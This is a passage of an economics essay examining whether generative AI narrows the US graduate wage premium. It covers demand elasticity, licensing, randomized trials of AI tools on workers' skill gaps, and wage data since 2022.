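If AI makes legal or financial advice cheaper, people who used to go without may buy it. Whether this keeps professionals employed depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If each lawyer at a firm becomes twice as productive and the price of a contract halves, sales double when the elasticity is 1, and the firm needs the same number of lawyers. At an elasticity of 1.5 it needs 41 percent more lawyers, and at 0.5 it needs 29 percent fewer. Imas and Gans both treat demand as one of the main conditions for AI to increase employment in a job.

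The condition becomes harder to meet as AI does more of the work, because the cost of running AI keeps the price from falling by as large a percentage as the lawyers' hours. This holds even if AI costs a tenth as much as a lawyer for the same work.

| Share of the work AI does | New price, compared with the old | Sales needed to employ as many lawyers | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 2 times | 1.2 |
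| 90% | 19% | 10 times | 1.4 |
| 99% | 11% | 100 times | 2.1 |

Demand for contracts is unlikely to stay that elastic after a tenfold increase, because most people need only a few. If AI does all of the work, extra sales create no jobs for lawyers, however elastic demand is. Extra demand raises the premium only if it benefits graduates more than non-graduates. More clients for property lawyers probably mean more work for estate agents and removal firms too.

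### Fewer students

If a degree pays less, fewer people should enrol, and the race model implies that the premium will recover as graduates become scarcer. The 1970s are the best test of this. The labour economist Richard Freeman published *The Overeducated American* in 1976, when pay for new graduates was falling and the Bureau of Labor Statistics and others were forecasting a surplus of graduates. According to the summary in *The overeducated American?* (Smith and Welch, 1978), Freeman argued that returns had fallen so fast since 1970 that further investment in college would be marginal at best, probably for many years.

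Smith and Welch replied that Freeman had at best exaggerated the oversupply of graduates, and that the real problem was unusually large groups of young people entering the labour market at once. The premium had fallen, as Freeman said, but the fall ended sooner than he expected. The premium then rose more steeply than ever, nearly doubling for new graduates between 1979 and 1987.

Students responded to the weak job market. Freeman (1981), in *Implications of the Changing U.S. Labor Market for Higher Education*, found that enrolment dropped quickly in fields with poor job prospects and rose in others, such as engineering. Liberal arts colleges suffered while professional schools gained. Conversely, *Is An Oversupply of College Graduates Coming?*, a working paper from Cornell University, attributes the rise in college attendance in the 1980s to graduates' rising relative pay.

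This correction is slow because new graduates are a small part of the workforce. Suppose the share of each age group getting a degree drops from 40 to 32 percent. After ten years, about a quarter of the workforce has been replaced, so the graduate share of all workers has fallen only from 40 to 38 percent. That raises the premium by 5.3 log points if the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates is 1.6, and by 1.4 if it is 6. Even with the lower elasticity, the ten-year gain would barely reverse the fall of 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026.

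Demand for graduates kept growing in the 1970s and 1980s, so slower growth in supply was enough to make the premium rise again. AI could break that pattern by adding to the supply of graduate work faster than students can reduce it by choosing not to go to college. In the example, AI that was a perfect substitute for graduates would cancel the decade's correction if it added about 9 percent to the total amount of graduate work. Once the price of AI sets graduate pay, the number of students no longer affects that pay. Freeman's mistake is a good reason not to extrapolate from a few years of falling premiums, but the recovery that followed depended on employers having no other source of graduate work.

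Universities could also keep up enrolment in courses that teach the wrong skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education planner who divides students' time between two skills. AI makes the first skill, such as routine coding, easier to teach but lowers what employers will pay for it. A planner who sees only the teaching gains moves time towards that skill, while one who foresees the fall in pay moves time away from it. The gap between their choices widens as AI spreads.

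To illustrate how much this could lower earnings, suppose each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and the two skills start with equal pay and equal teaching time. AI then lets students learn the first skill 20 percent faster but cuts its pay by 40 percent. The short-sighted planner gives the first skill 59 percent of teaching time, and the forward-looking one gives it 34 percent. Their students' earnings differ by only about 3 percent, because the short-sighted planner's students still learn a good deal of the second skill. If the first skill's pay falls by 80 percent instead, the difference is 20 percent.

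Peterson's conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and the skills they rated highest tended to be the ones that an AI-generated index ranked as easiest to replace. But the sample is tiny, and the index measures expectations, not what has happened to pay. Freeman's enrolment data also give reason for doubt, since students in the 1970s left declining fields without waiting for planners. However, they were reacting to job markets that had already weakened, and anyone choosing a degree by today's pay will graduate several years later into a different market.

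### Licences and professional rules

The law reserves some work, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court, for people with particular qualifications. These rules can keep graduates' pay high even when AI could do the work.

However, licensing rules also keep pay high, which gives firms more reason to automate whatever the rules allow. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) include licensing among the things that raise workers' pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a licensed professional costs $100 an hour, could earn $60 in other work, and competes with AI that costs $80. The firm automates, although using the professional would have cost society only $60, the value of the other work given up. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation tends to target tasks with this extra pay, so the extra pay disappears along with the jobs.

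Even a rule that a professional must approve the finished work protects only some graduates. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a job's bundle of tasks can save the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated tasks. For example, a law firm might keep the partner who has to sign a document, at the same pay, but stop hiring the junior graduates who used to draft it.

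Electricians and hairdressers also need licences in many places, so licensing supports the pay of non-graduates as well as graduates. It restricts who may sell a service but not where people look for help. A client can legally take a question to a chatbot instead of a lawyer, which reduces the demand for lawyers.

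## Experiments on whether AI narrows skill gaps

AI should help weaker workers most if it makes tasks simpler, but stronger workers most if it takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves the hard ones. Economists have tested both ideas by giving AI tools to some people and not others. In most of these experiments the weaker workers gained more, but applying the results to the graduate premium is harder than it looks.

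In a randomised trial, people are assigned by chance to get the tool or go without it, so on average the two groups differ only in having it. If a firm won't randomise, economists can use a staggered rollout, in which teams get the tool at different dates, and compare teams that have it with teams still waiting.

### The first trials

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first trials in 2023, with 444 college-educated professionals. Everyone did a writing task typical of their job without AI, and then half could use ChatGPT for a second task. The ChatGPT users finished 40 percent faster, and independent reviewers rated their work 18 percent higher, according to a review of AI trials by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026).

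A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined the staggered rollout of an AI tool to 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The tool was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and suggested what to ask and how to explain the answer. Leigh (2026) explains in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with six months' experience who did not. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little, according to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). One likely reason is that the tool mostly suggested methods they already used.

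In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with a coding assistant. The table gives the results of all four studies as Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

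| Study | People | Average gain | Weaker or newer workers | Stronger or more experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved an hour | 30–34% | Little change |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Quality up over 40% | 43% | 17% |
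| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gain | Smaller gain |

If the better half of the consultants had started 40 percent ahead of the others, these gains would have cut their lead to about 15 percent.

The consultants' gains came from tasks that GPT-4 did well, such as developing and marketing a new product. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set a task they chose because GPT-4 did it badly. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the right answer depended on details in the notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without it. The model produced a fluent case for the wrong recommendation, and many consultants accepted it.

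*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where their analysis improved, the weakest students gained the most.

All of these trials used models that are now several generations old. Newer models would very probably do well on the task that GPT-4 failed, but people would still encounter other tasks where their tools fail.

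### Comparing people by education

Everyone in Noy and Zhang's trial had a degree, and the studies of agents, consultants and developers each compared people in one occupation. Employers had already selected those people for the same work, so they differed much less than graduates and non-graduates do.

Cruces and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting participants outside of firms. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve online. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about trouble at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, based on the text, figure and table in a short attached report. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The less-educated group had a high school diploma or had finished less than half of a post-secondary course, and the more-educated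 group had finished more than half of one.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less-educated group | 0.00 | 1.24 |
| More-educated group | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

*Average score, in standard deviations of the less-educated group's unaided scores.*

AI closed three quarters of the gap, and the less-educated group with AI scored far higher than the more-educated group without it. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. Scores still varied widely among people with the assistant, so the gap did not narrow simply because everyone reached the top of the scale. Cruces and colleagues noticed more-educated participants tended to write more structured prompts, which may explain why they kept a small lead.

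An AI model, GPT-5 mini, graded the answers and may have favoured text written by another AI. However, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used the assistant, and their marks agreed closely with the model's. The design of the task is a bigger limitation. The assistant already had the report, so participants did not need to know which facts mattered or where to find them, whereas workers usually do. Cruces and colleagues also designed the problem to be hard for less-educated people. They mention a British study by Haslberger and colleagues in which, without AI, people with more education did no better than others, so there was no gap to close.

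The more-educated group included people from technical institutes as well as universities, and about 29 percent of them had not finished their course. The result holds when Cruces and colleagues count only those who finished. Despite the mixed group, this trial comes closer than any other to the comparison between graduates and non-graduates that defines the graduate premium.

### Why stronger workers sometimes gain more

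Cruces and colleagues also list studies in which AI helped stronger performers more. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no significant effect on average revenue or profit, because businesses that were already doing well gained and weaker ones lost. In 2024, Roldan studied a university debating competition in which the more able debaters gained more from AI. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) followed more than 160,000 software developers and found that experienced developers got the productivity gains from AI, while beginners benefited little. Because this study was not a trial, its results may partly reflect which developers chose to use AI and what they used it for.

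*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Those who used the model performed better on average, but how much each person gained depended on how well they could prompt it, check its answers and apply them.

Checking probably matters most. Suppose a worker keeps every correct answer from the AI, and redoes the task alone on noticing a wrong one. The chance of a right result is then:

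chance with AI = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *s*

Here *q* is how often the AI is right, *d* is the chance that the worker notices a wrong answer, and *s* is the chance that the worker gets the task right alone. For example, a weaker worker might have an *s* of 40 percent and a *d* of 20 percent, and a stronger one an *s* of 80 percent and a *d* of 90 percent.

| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in points |
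|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| AI right 90% of the time | 91% | 97% | 6 |
| AI right 60% of the time | 63% | 89% | 26 |
| AI right 25% of the time | 31% | 79% | 48 |

A reliable AI nearly removes the gap because the result hardly depends on the worker. With an unreliable one, the weaker worker does worse than they would alone and the gap widens. Customer support resembles the second row, since customers ask similar questions and the company's records contain good answers. The Kenyan entrepreneurs were probably closer to the last row, because they had to choose advice that suited their business and carry it out.

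People also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites a study in which developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 20 percent slower. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported doing more of it.

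As models improve, AI becomes more reliable at any given task and the skill gap on that task shrinks. But people then give AI harder tasks, where it is less reliable and its mistakes take more expertise to spot. The early trials found narrower gaps partly because they mostly tested tasks that AI already did well.

### Skill without the tool

Gains in output from using AI might disappear when people stop using it. In Cruces and colleagues' trial, everyone answered follow-up questions without AI straight after the task. The less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, but 0.20 lower than the more-educated people who had used it. AI had narrowed the gap in performance on the task far more than the gap in understanding.

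*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The researchers randomly assigned 90 of them to use an unreleased Google tool for drafting patents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for part of the trial. The other 43 worked as usual. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product, and attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

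AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations in the first round and 0.38 in the second. The first-round gain would move an average lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved more than senior ones.

In the second round, every lawyer also corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. The errors resembled those that senior lawyers look for when they review a colleague's work, such as a word like "essential" that needlessly narrows what the patent covers. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Among juniors there was no average difference, but the scores of those who had used AI were more spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, as Autor and Rodchenko explain in Google Research's *Does better work always mean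 better workers?*

Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". On this view, people need some expertise to learn from an AI's suggestions. For example, a junior lawyer who accepts a badly worded claim misses the practice in judging claims that a senior lawyer gets by rejecting it.

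The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who completed the unaided task, seven of whom had not used AI, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean software developers' forum. With groups of 17 and seven and a standard deviation of one in each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.45. The trial could therefore have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. Google also paid for the study, employed six of its seven authors and was a client of the firms involved. Random assignment and blind grading protect against most of the bias this could cause, but not against the choice of a task or tool that suits AI.

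Law students seem to have fared better. Schwarcz, a legal scholar who worked on the GPT-4 trial, also worked on a newer experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Midwest Frontier AI, it compared students who used AI from the outset with students who used it only for a final edit. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that those who started with AI did better on later work, even after losing access to it. These students used AI to make sense of unfamiliar legal sources, whereas the patent juniors used it to produce documents. Using AI to understand material may build more skill than using it to complete work, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

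Experts can also lose skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a study of doctors who had begun using an AI system that spots precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found such growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the system was introduced. The system was not assigned at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

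Much of the premium builds up through learning at work, so if juniors learn less, the premium would shrink mainly in later decades. In the meantime, senior professionals who already have the expertise could pull further ahead, widening the gaps among graduates.

### AI skills on a CV

AI could also weaken the premium if employers accepted skill with AI in place of a degree. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, which of two fictional candidates they would interview. Participants compared 22,195 pairs of CVs for jobs as office assistants, software engineers and graphic designers. Some CVs listed AI skills, either self-reported or certified by LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

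AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points overall. In many pairs, the candidate with AI skills had less education than the rival. For an office assistant job, for example, a candidate with a high school diploma and a vocational certificate might compete with one who has a bachelor's degree. The table uses Stephany and colleagues' estimates to show the interview chances of a less-educated candidate who would be chosen 35 percent of the time without AI skills. The 35 percent is only an illustration. A chance of 50 percent means that recruiters had no preference between the two candidates.

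| Job | Candidate claims AI skills | Candidate has a university AI certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 58% | 60% |
| Software engineer | 56% | 52% |
| Graphic designer | 45% | 45% |

AI skills made up for the missing degree in the office job and probably came close to doing so in software. In design they made up for it only partly, and 44 percent of recruiters' comments on AI skills were negative. Recruiters who often used AI rewarded the skills much more than those who rarely did.

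Stephany and colleagues suggest that a university's AI certificate partly substitutes for a bachelor's degree in office jobs. The evidence for the certificate is thin, because it did only slightly better than the candidate's own claim to have AI skills, and the difference was within the margin of error. Certificates from LinkedIn and technology companies did worse than the claim.

A more basic problem with reading these results as a threat to the degree is that only the less-educated candidate had AI skills. Graduates can add a line about AI to their CVs as easily as anyone else, and have as much reason to. Once both candidates list the same skills, recruiters may well go back to choosing the one with the degree, much as clients on Freelancer.com stopped paying for tailored cover letters when everybody could produce them. The experiment also measured invitations to imaginary interviews, in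 which recruiters had nothing at stake, and did not measure pay.

### From output to pay

Even a perfectly designed trial would fall well short of showing how AI affects the graduate premium, partly because of whom it compares. When AI helps weaker consultants more than stronger ones, it narrows the gap among graduates. But the consultants also gained about 30 percent on average. If their pay rose by as much and nobody else's changed, a consultant who had earned 78 percent more than a non-graduate would now earn 131 percent more. AI could therefore reduce inequality among graduates while raising the graduate premium.

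But pay need not rise with output, because clients may get most of the gain through lower fees. In a trial cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, translators earned 16 percent more per minute with more advanced models. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a catalogue of research, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 1 percent. That study isn't a randomised trial and covers only about the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, so pay may have had little time to adjust.

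In trials, researchers also decide who uses AI, whereas at work people mostly decide for themselves. Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that use is concentrated among people with more skill and higher incomes. Cruces and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much this matters. Some people offered the assistant ignored it, and some in the other group probably used AI secretly. Allowing for both, AI raised a less-educated user's score by about 1.8 standard deviations and a more-educated user's by about 1.2. The gap therefore narrows only if the share of less-educated people who use AI is more than two thirds of the share among the more educated. If 80 percent of the more-educated group used it and 40 percent of the less-educated group did, the gap would grow from 0.55 to about 0.8 standard deviations.

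In the Argentine sample, 68 percent of the less-educated group and 77 percent of the more-educated group had used AI before, both well above that threshold. But having tried a chatbot is very different from using one well at work every day, and many less-educated people have jobs that rarely involve a computer.

How firms divide work is the hardest thing to capture in a trial. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that trials give everyone the same task, while juniors and seniors in real firms do different ones. Suppose a junior lawyer drafts four contracts a day, a senior could draft eight, and AI lets either of them draft ten. A trial would show that AI had closed the gap. But in the firm, seniors review contracts instead of drafting them. If a senior can review ten a day, the firm used to need two and a half juniors for each senior and now needs one, so demand for juniors could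 fall sharply even though AI helped them most.

Most trials are too short for such changes to appear. Noy and Zhang's participants spent minutes on each task, and Cruces and colleagues' participants took 21 minutes on average. Dillon and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Over six months, the workers with Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but *Empirical Economics of AI* records no detectable change in the mix of tasks they did. Employees can use a new tool to answer email faster, but only the firm can redesign their jobs or stop hiring for them. In *LAIbor Economics*, his lecture slides for MIT students, Autor (2026) writes that economists know almost nothing yet about how firms reorganise around AI, because research has concentrated on individual workers. Computers raised the demand for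 graduates over decades, largely through such reorganisation.

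## Pay in the United States since 2022

The American graduate premium has been falling since 2022 at roughly the pace of the 1970s. It dropped from 0.626 to 0.575 in four years in the hourly data that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín analysed, according to their abstract on Marginal Revolution. The College Investor's *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026), which summarises their paper, dates the premium's peak to the mid-2010s.

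After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 percent between 2022 and 2026, while non-graduates' pay rose by about 3.3 percent. Non-graduates' gains account for about three fifths of the narrowing in the pay gap, and graduates' losses account for the rest. This split doesn't identify the cause, because if general growth would have raised everyone's pay by 3.3 percent, whatever held graduates back explains all of the narrowing.

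Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call this the first period since at least the 1980s in which real graduate pay fell. Whether it was the first depends on the pay measure, since Bengali and colleagues found that real weekly pay for people whose highest degree is a bachelor's began to fall slowly around 2000.

### Whether demand for graduates fell

The paper's boldest claim is that employers' relative demand for graduates has been shrinking, for the first time over several years in a series that starts in 1914. Whether that is right depends on the elasticity of substitution and on how fast the supply of graduates grew. Rearranging the race model's equation gives:

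growth in demand = σ × change in the premium + growth in relative supply

The premium fell by 5.1 log points in four years, or about 1.3 a year. Relative supply grew by about 2.0 log points a year from 1999 to 2017. If it kept growing at that pace and σ is 1.62, as Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated, demand changed by 1.62 × (−1.275) + 2.0, or about −0.1 log points a year, which is close to zero. Other values give very different answers.

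| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Supply grows 1 a year | Supply grows 2 a year | Supply grows 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 1.62 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 4 | −4.1 | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| 6 | −6.7 | −5.7 | −4.7 |

*Growth in relative demand for graduates, 2022–2026, in log points a year.*

If σ is 1.62, demand fell only if relative supply grew by less than 2.1 log points a year. If σ is 6, the value that Bengali and colleagues estimated for the years since 1997, demand fell steeply. But the same formula then also gives falling demand from 1914 to 1939 and from 1939 to 1959, so the recent fall would not be the first. The comparison with earlier decades is weak because a four-year fall in the 1940s could have begun and ended between two censuses.

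It is much safer to infer that growth in demand for graduates slowed than that demand fell. For 1999 to 2017 the formula gives growth of 2.2 to 3.2 log points a year, depending on σ, and every figure in the table is lower than the corresponding figure for those years. But this does not show that firms wanted fewer graduates. Measured demand is a residual, so a shortage of waiters that pushed up their pay would also lower it.

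### The share that AI accounts for

To estimate AI's part, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for how much of its work a language model could speed up. The average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 in 2022 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. By 2026, pay in a fully exposed occupation had fallen by 0.086 in logs relative to pay in an occupation with no exposure. Multiplying the gap in exposure by the effect of exposure gives AI's contribution to the premium:

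(0.473 − 0.302) × (−0.086) = −0.0147

That is about 1.5 log points of the 5.1-point fall, or 29 percent with these rounded inputs. The abstract reports roughly 28 percent, and The College Investor gives a range of 28 to 32 percent. The share is modest because non-graduates' jobs are exposed to AI too. AI could explain the whole fall in this way only if the pay penalty for full exposure were about 0.30, more than three times the estimate.

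The main reason not to read this as an effect of AI is that exposed occupations also tend to pay well. Across 767 occupations, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.42 between exposure to language models and the log of average pay. Mean exposure rises from 0.18 in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations to 0.50 in the second-highest-paid tenth. If pay had grown 2.7 log points more in the lowest-paid tenth than in the second-highest for reasons unrelated to AI, a simple comparison by exposure would show a pay penalty of about 0.086 per unit of exposure. Low-paid workers' pay did grow faster after the pandemic, when employers competed hard for them.

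Roughly 70 percent of the fall, or about 3.6 log points, remains unexplained. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, went further, writing, "I do not see AI as driving these changes." He gave no reason, but the paper's estimate also implies that most of the fall has a cause other than AI. Determining whether AI contributed at all requires evidence that separates exposure from pay more carefully.

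### Pay in exposed occupations

The same economists, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), attempted this separation in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, a study of jobs in information, finance, real estate, professional services, management and administrative support. They compared occupations within the same industry and year, so a slump that hit a whole industry equally would not affect the result. They also allowed for how easily people could work remotely in each occupation. They used the government's survey of employers and data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements. The Revelio data let them compare occupations within the same firm.

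They report how much further pay fell, relative to its trend before ChatGPT, in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 10th.

| Pay measure | Latest year | Change in relative pay |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, all workers (official data) | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
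| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

Advertised and starting pay should change first, because firms rarely cut the pay of existing employees but can easily offer new recruits less. If so, the effect on all workers should grow as new recruits replace older ones. It had not grown by 2025, when the gap in the official data narrowed to 4.9 percent from 6.7 percent in 2024.

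Starting pay fell more overall than at any single level of seniority. This suggests that the mix of new positions also shifted towards lower-paid ones, although the samples differ slightly. Pay fell at least as much for junior workers over 40 as for younger juniors, so seniority level seems to matter more than age.

The size of the effect in the official data is uncertain. Azar and colleagues give some occupations extra weight to make the more and less exposed ones comparable. Without that adjustment, their average estimate for 2023 to 2025 drops from 4.6 percent to about 1.3 percent, and with another weighting method it rises to nearly 7 percent. The results from Revelio look more robust. Revelio estimates starting pay partly from job titles, locations and other sources, but advertised pay, which it observes directly, also fell. The fall persists when the researchers compare people in the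 same broad occupation whose detailed jobs are more exposed in some firms or cities than in others.

Pay also fell more where AI appears to be in use. It fell by about 7 percent on average in groups of workers where somebody listed a generative AI skill on a professional profile, compared with 3 percent where nobody did. Starting pay was still 8 to 9 percent higher for people who listed such skills than for similar colleagues who didn't. These comparisons do not show that AI caused the differences, since firms under pressure to cut costs might adopt AI and lower pay at the same time.

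The likely cause is that workers lost bargaining power. In the more exposed occupations, the share of workers moving straight to another employer each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent. The share leaving for a long spell without a job did not change detectably, and neither did total employment in the official data. A worker with an outside offer can ask for a raise, so fewer offers mean weaker pay growth even if nobody loses a job. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), which used government surveys, also found that job-switching fell more among workers with high AI exposure. But offers to office workers could have fallen for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot rule out every shock to a particular kind of job.

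This evidence makes it more plausible that AI has had some effect on pay, but it compares occupations, while the premium is the pay gap between people with and without degrees. Many non-graduates hold junior jobs in these industries, such as customer service and bookkeeping, and lower pay in those jobs would widen the premium.

### The return to a year of schooling

AI could also shrink the gap between graduates and non-graduates within the same occupation, which the exposure calculation leaves out. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for this effect. In their model, a worker's output depends on codified knowledge, *Z*, and practical knowledge from experience, *T*:

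output = constant × [α*Z*^ρ + (1 − α)*T*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Z* = *E* + *M*

*E* is the codified knowledge the worker acquired at school and university, and *M* is the codified knowledge AI supplies. They are added together because they are perfect substitutes in the model. Pay is proportional to output among workers in the same occupation.

AI narrows the gap because it adds the same amount to everyone. If one worker has 100 units of codified knowledge and a better-educated colleague has 130, the second is 30 percent ahead. Once AI gives each of them 50 more, the lead is 180 to 150, or 20 percent. The model's return to a year of schooling is:

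return = λ × θ × *E*/(*E* + *M*)

Here λ is how much a year of schooling adds to codified knowledge, in log points, and θ is the share of output that comes from codified knowledge. If λ is 10 and θ is 0.75, the return to a year of schooling without AI is 7.5 log points. If AI then supplies 8 percent as much codified knowledge as the worker already has, the return falls to about 6.9.

The return to experience can instead rise if codified and practical knowledge are complements, because practical knowledge becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easier to obtain. The rise should be largest in the first years of work, when people learn fastest from practice. But some experience is knowledge of methods that AI replaces, and later in a career the lost value of that knowledge can outweigh the gain.

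To test the model, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 655,919 pay records from the Current Population Survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an AI exposure score that predates ChatGPT. They then compared the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations, such as lawyers, financial managers and software developers, with the quarter in the least exposed, such as truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. They estimated an extended Mincer equation that allowed the returns to schooling and experience to differ between the two groups and to change after November 2022.

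| Return to a year of schooling, in log points | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Least exposed occupations | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points more in the exposed occupations than in others (standard error 0.19), or 2.2 log points for four years of university. A graduate in an exposed occupation used to earn about 35 percent more than a similar colleague with four fewer years of schooling, and now earns about 32 percent more.

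The effect on the national premium is smaller, because most people work outside exposed occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earns 3.2 log points less than otherwise expected, and their equation implies a loss of 1.0 for a colleague with four fewer years of schooling. If half of all graduates and a tenth of non-graduates work in these occupations, and pay elsewhere is unaffected, average graduate pay falls by 1.6 log points and average non-graduate pay by 0.1, so the premium narrows by 1.5. That is about the same as AI's share in the calculation by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count much of the fall twice.

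The return to experience changed as the model predicts. For people with three years' experience, another year became worth 0.26 log points more than before. At 15 years there was no significant change, and at 25 years another year was worth 0.12 less. On the fitted curve, the gain relative to a newcomer with the same schooling peaks at about 2.8 log points, at about 18 years' experience, and disappears only at about 36 years. Newcomers have therefore fallen behind mid-career colleagues, which fits the large pay losses in junior positions. The late-career decline in the return is the weakest result, because pay at that stage may already have been changing before ChatGPT.

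### Testing the schooling result

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran many checks to see whether something other than ChatGPT could have produced the fall in the return to schooling.

| Check | Change in the return to a year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| Own returns for each occupation before ChatGPT | −0.58 |
| Same cap on high pay in every month | −0.53 |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −0.49 |
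| A different exposure score, based on tasks | −0.42 |
| Census Bureau's substitute values for top earners | −0.09 |
| Pretend release date of January 2020, data for 2018–2021 | −0.02 |

*Log points.*

The placebo test with a pretend release date found no effect, so the pandemic, which also hit office and manual work differently, does not produce the result alone. The gap between the two groups' returns was also steady in the four years before ChatGPT. A second placebo test failed. It compared the least exposed quarter of workers with the next quarter, where AI should have had little effect, and found a fall in the return to schooling of similar size to the main one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the gap between these two quarters was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and that the return to experience did not change in this comparison as it did in the exposed occupations. Their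 defence is reasonable, but the test shows that returns to schooling were falling in some occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

The treatment of very high pay is another weak point. Until March 2023 the survey recorded weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount, and in April 2023 it began to replace each top earner's pay with the group's average for that month. These limits affect 11.5 percent of the records in exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the others. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the affected workers' pay as unknown above a minimum and assume that log pay follows a normal distribution. When they used the Census Bureau's averages instead, the fall nearly vanished. They consider this check too harsh because it gives every top earner the same pay in a given month, whatever their schooling.

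Imposing the old cap on every month gives −0.53, which is good evidence that the rule change did not cause the result. That version relies on the same assumption about top earners' pay, though, so it cannot confirm the size of the fall. Absawy (2026) found a rising education premium with the same survey and a similar approach. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that the new rule raises top earners' recorded pay and so can inflate the premium after April 2023. The rule change therefore can't explain why the national premium fell.

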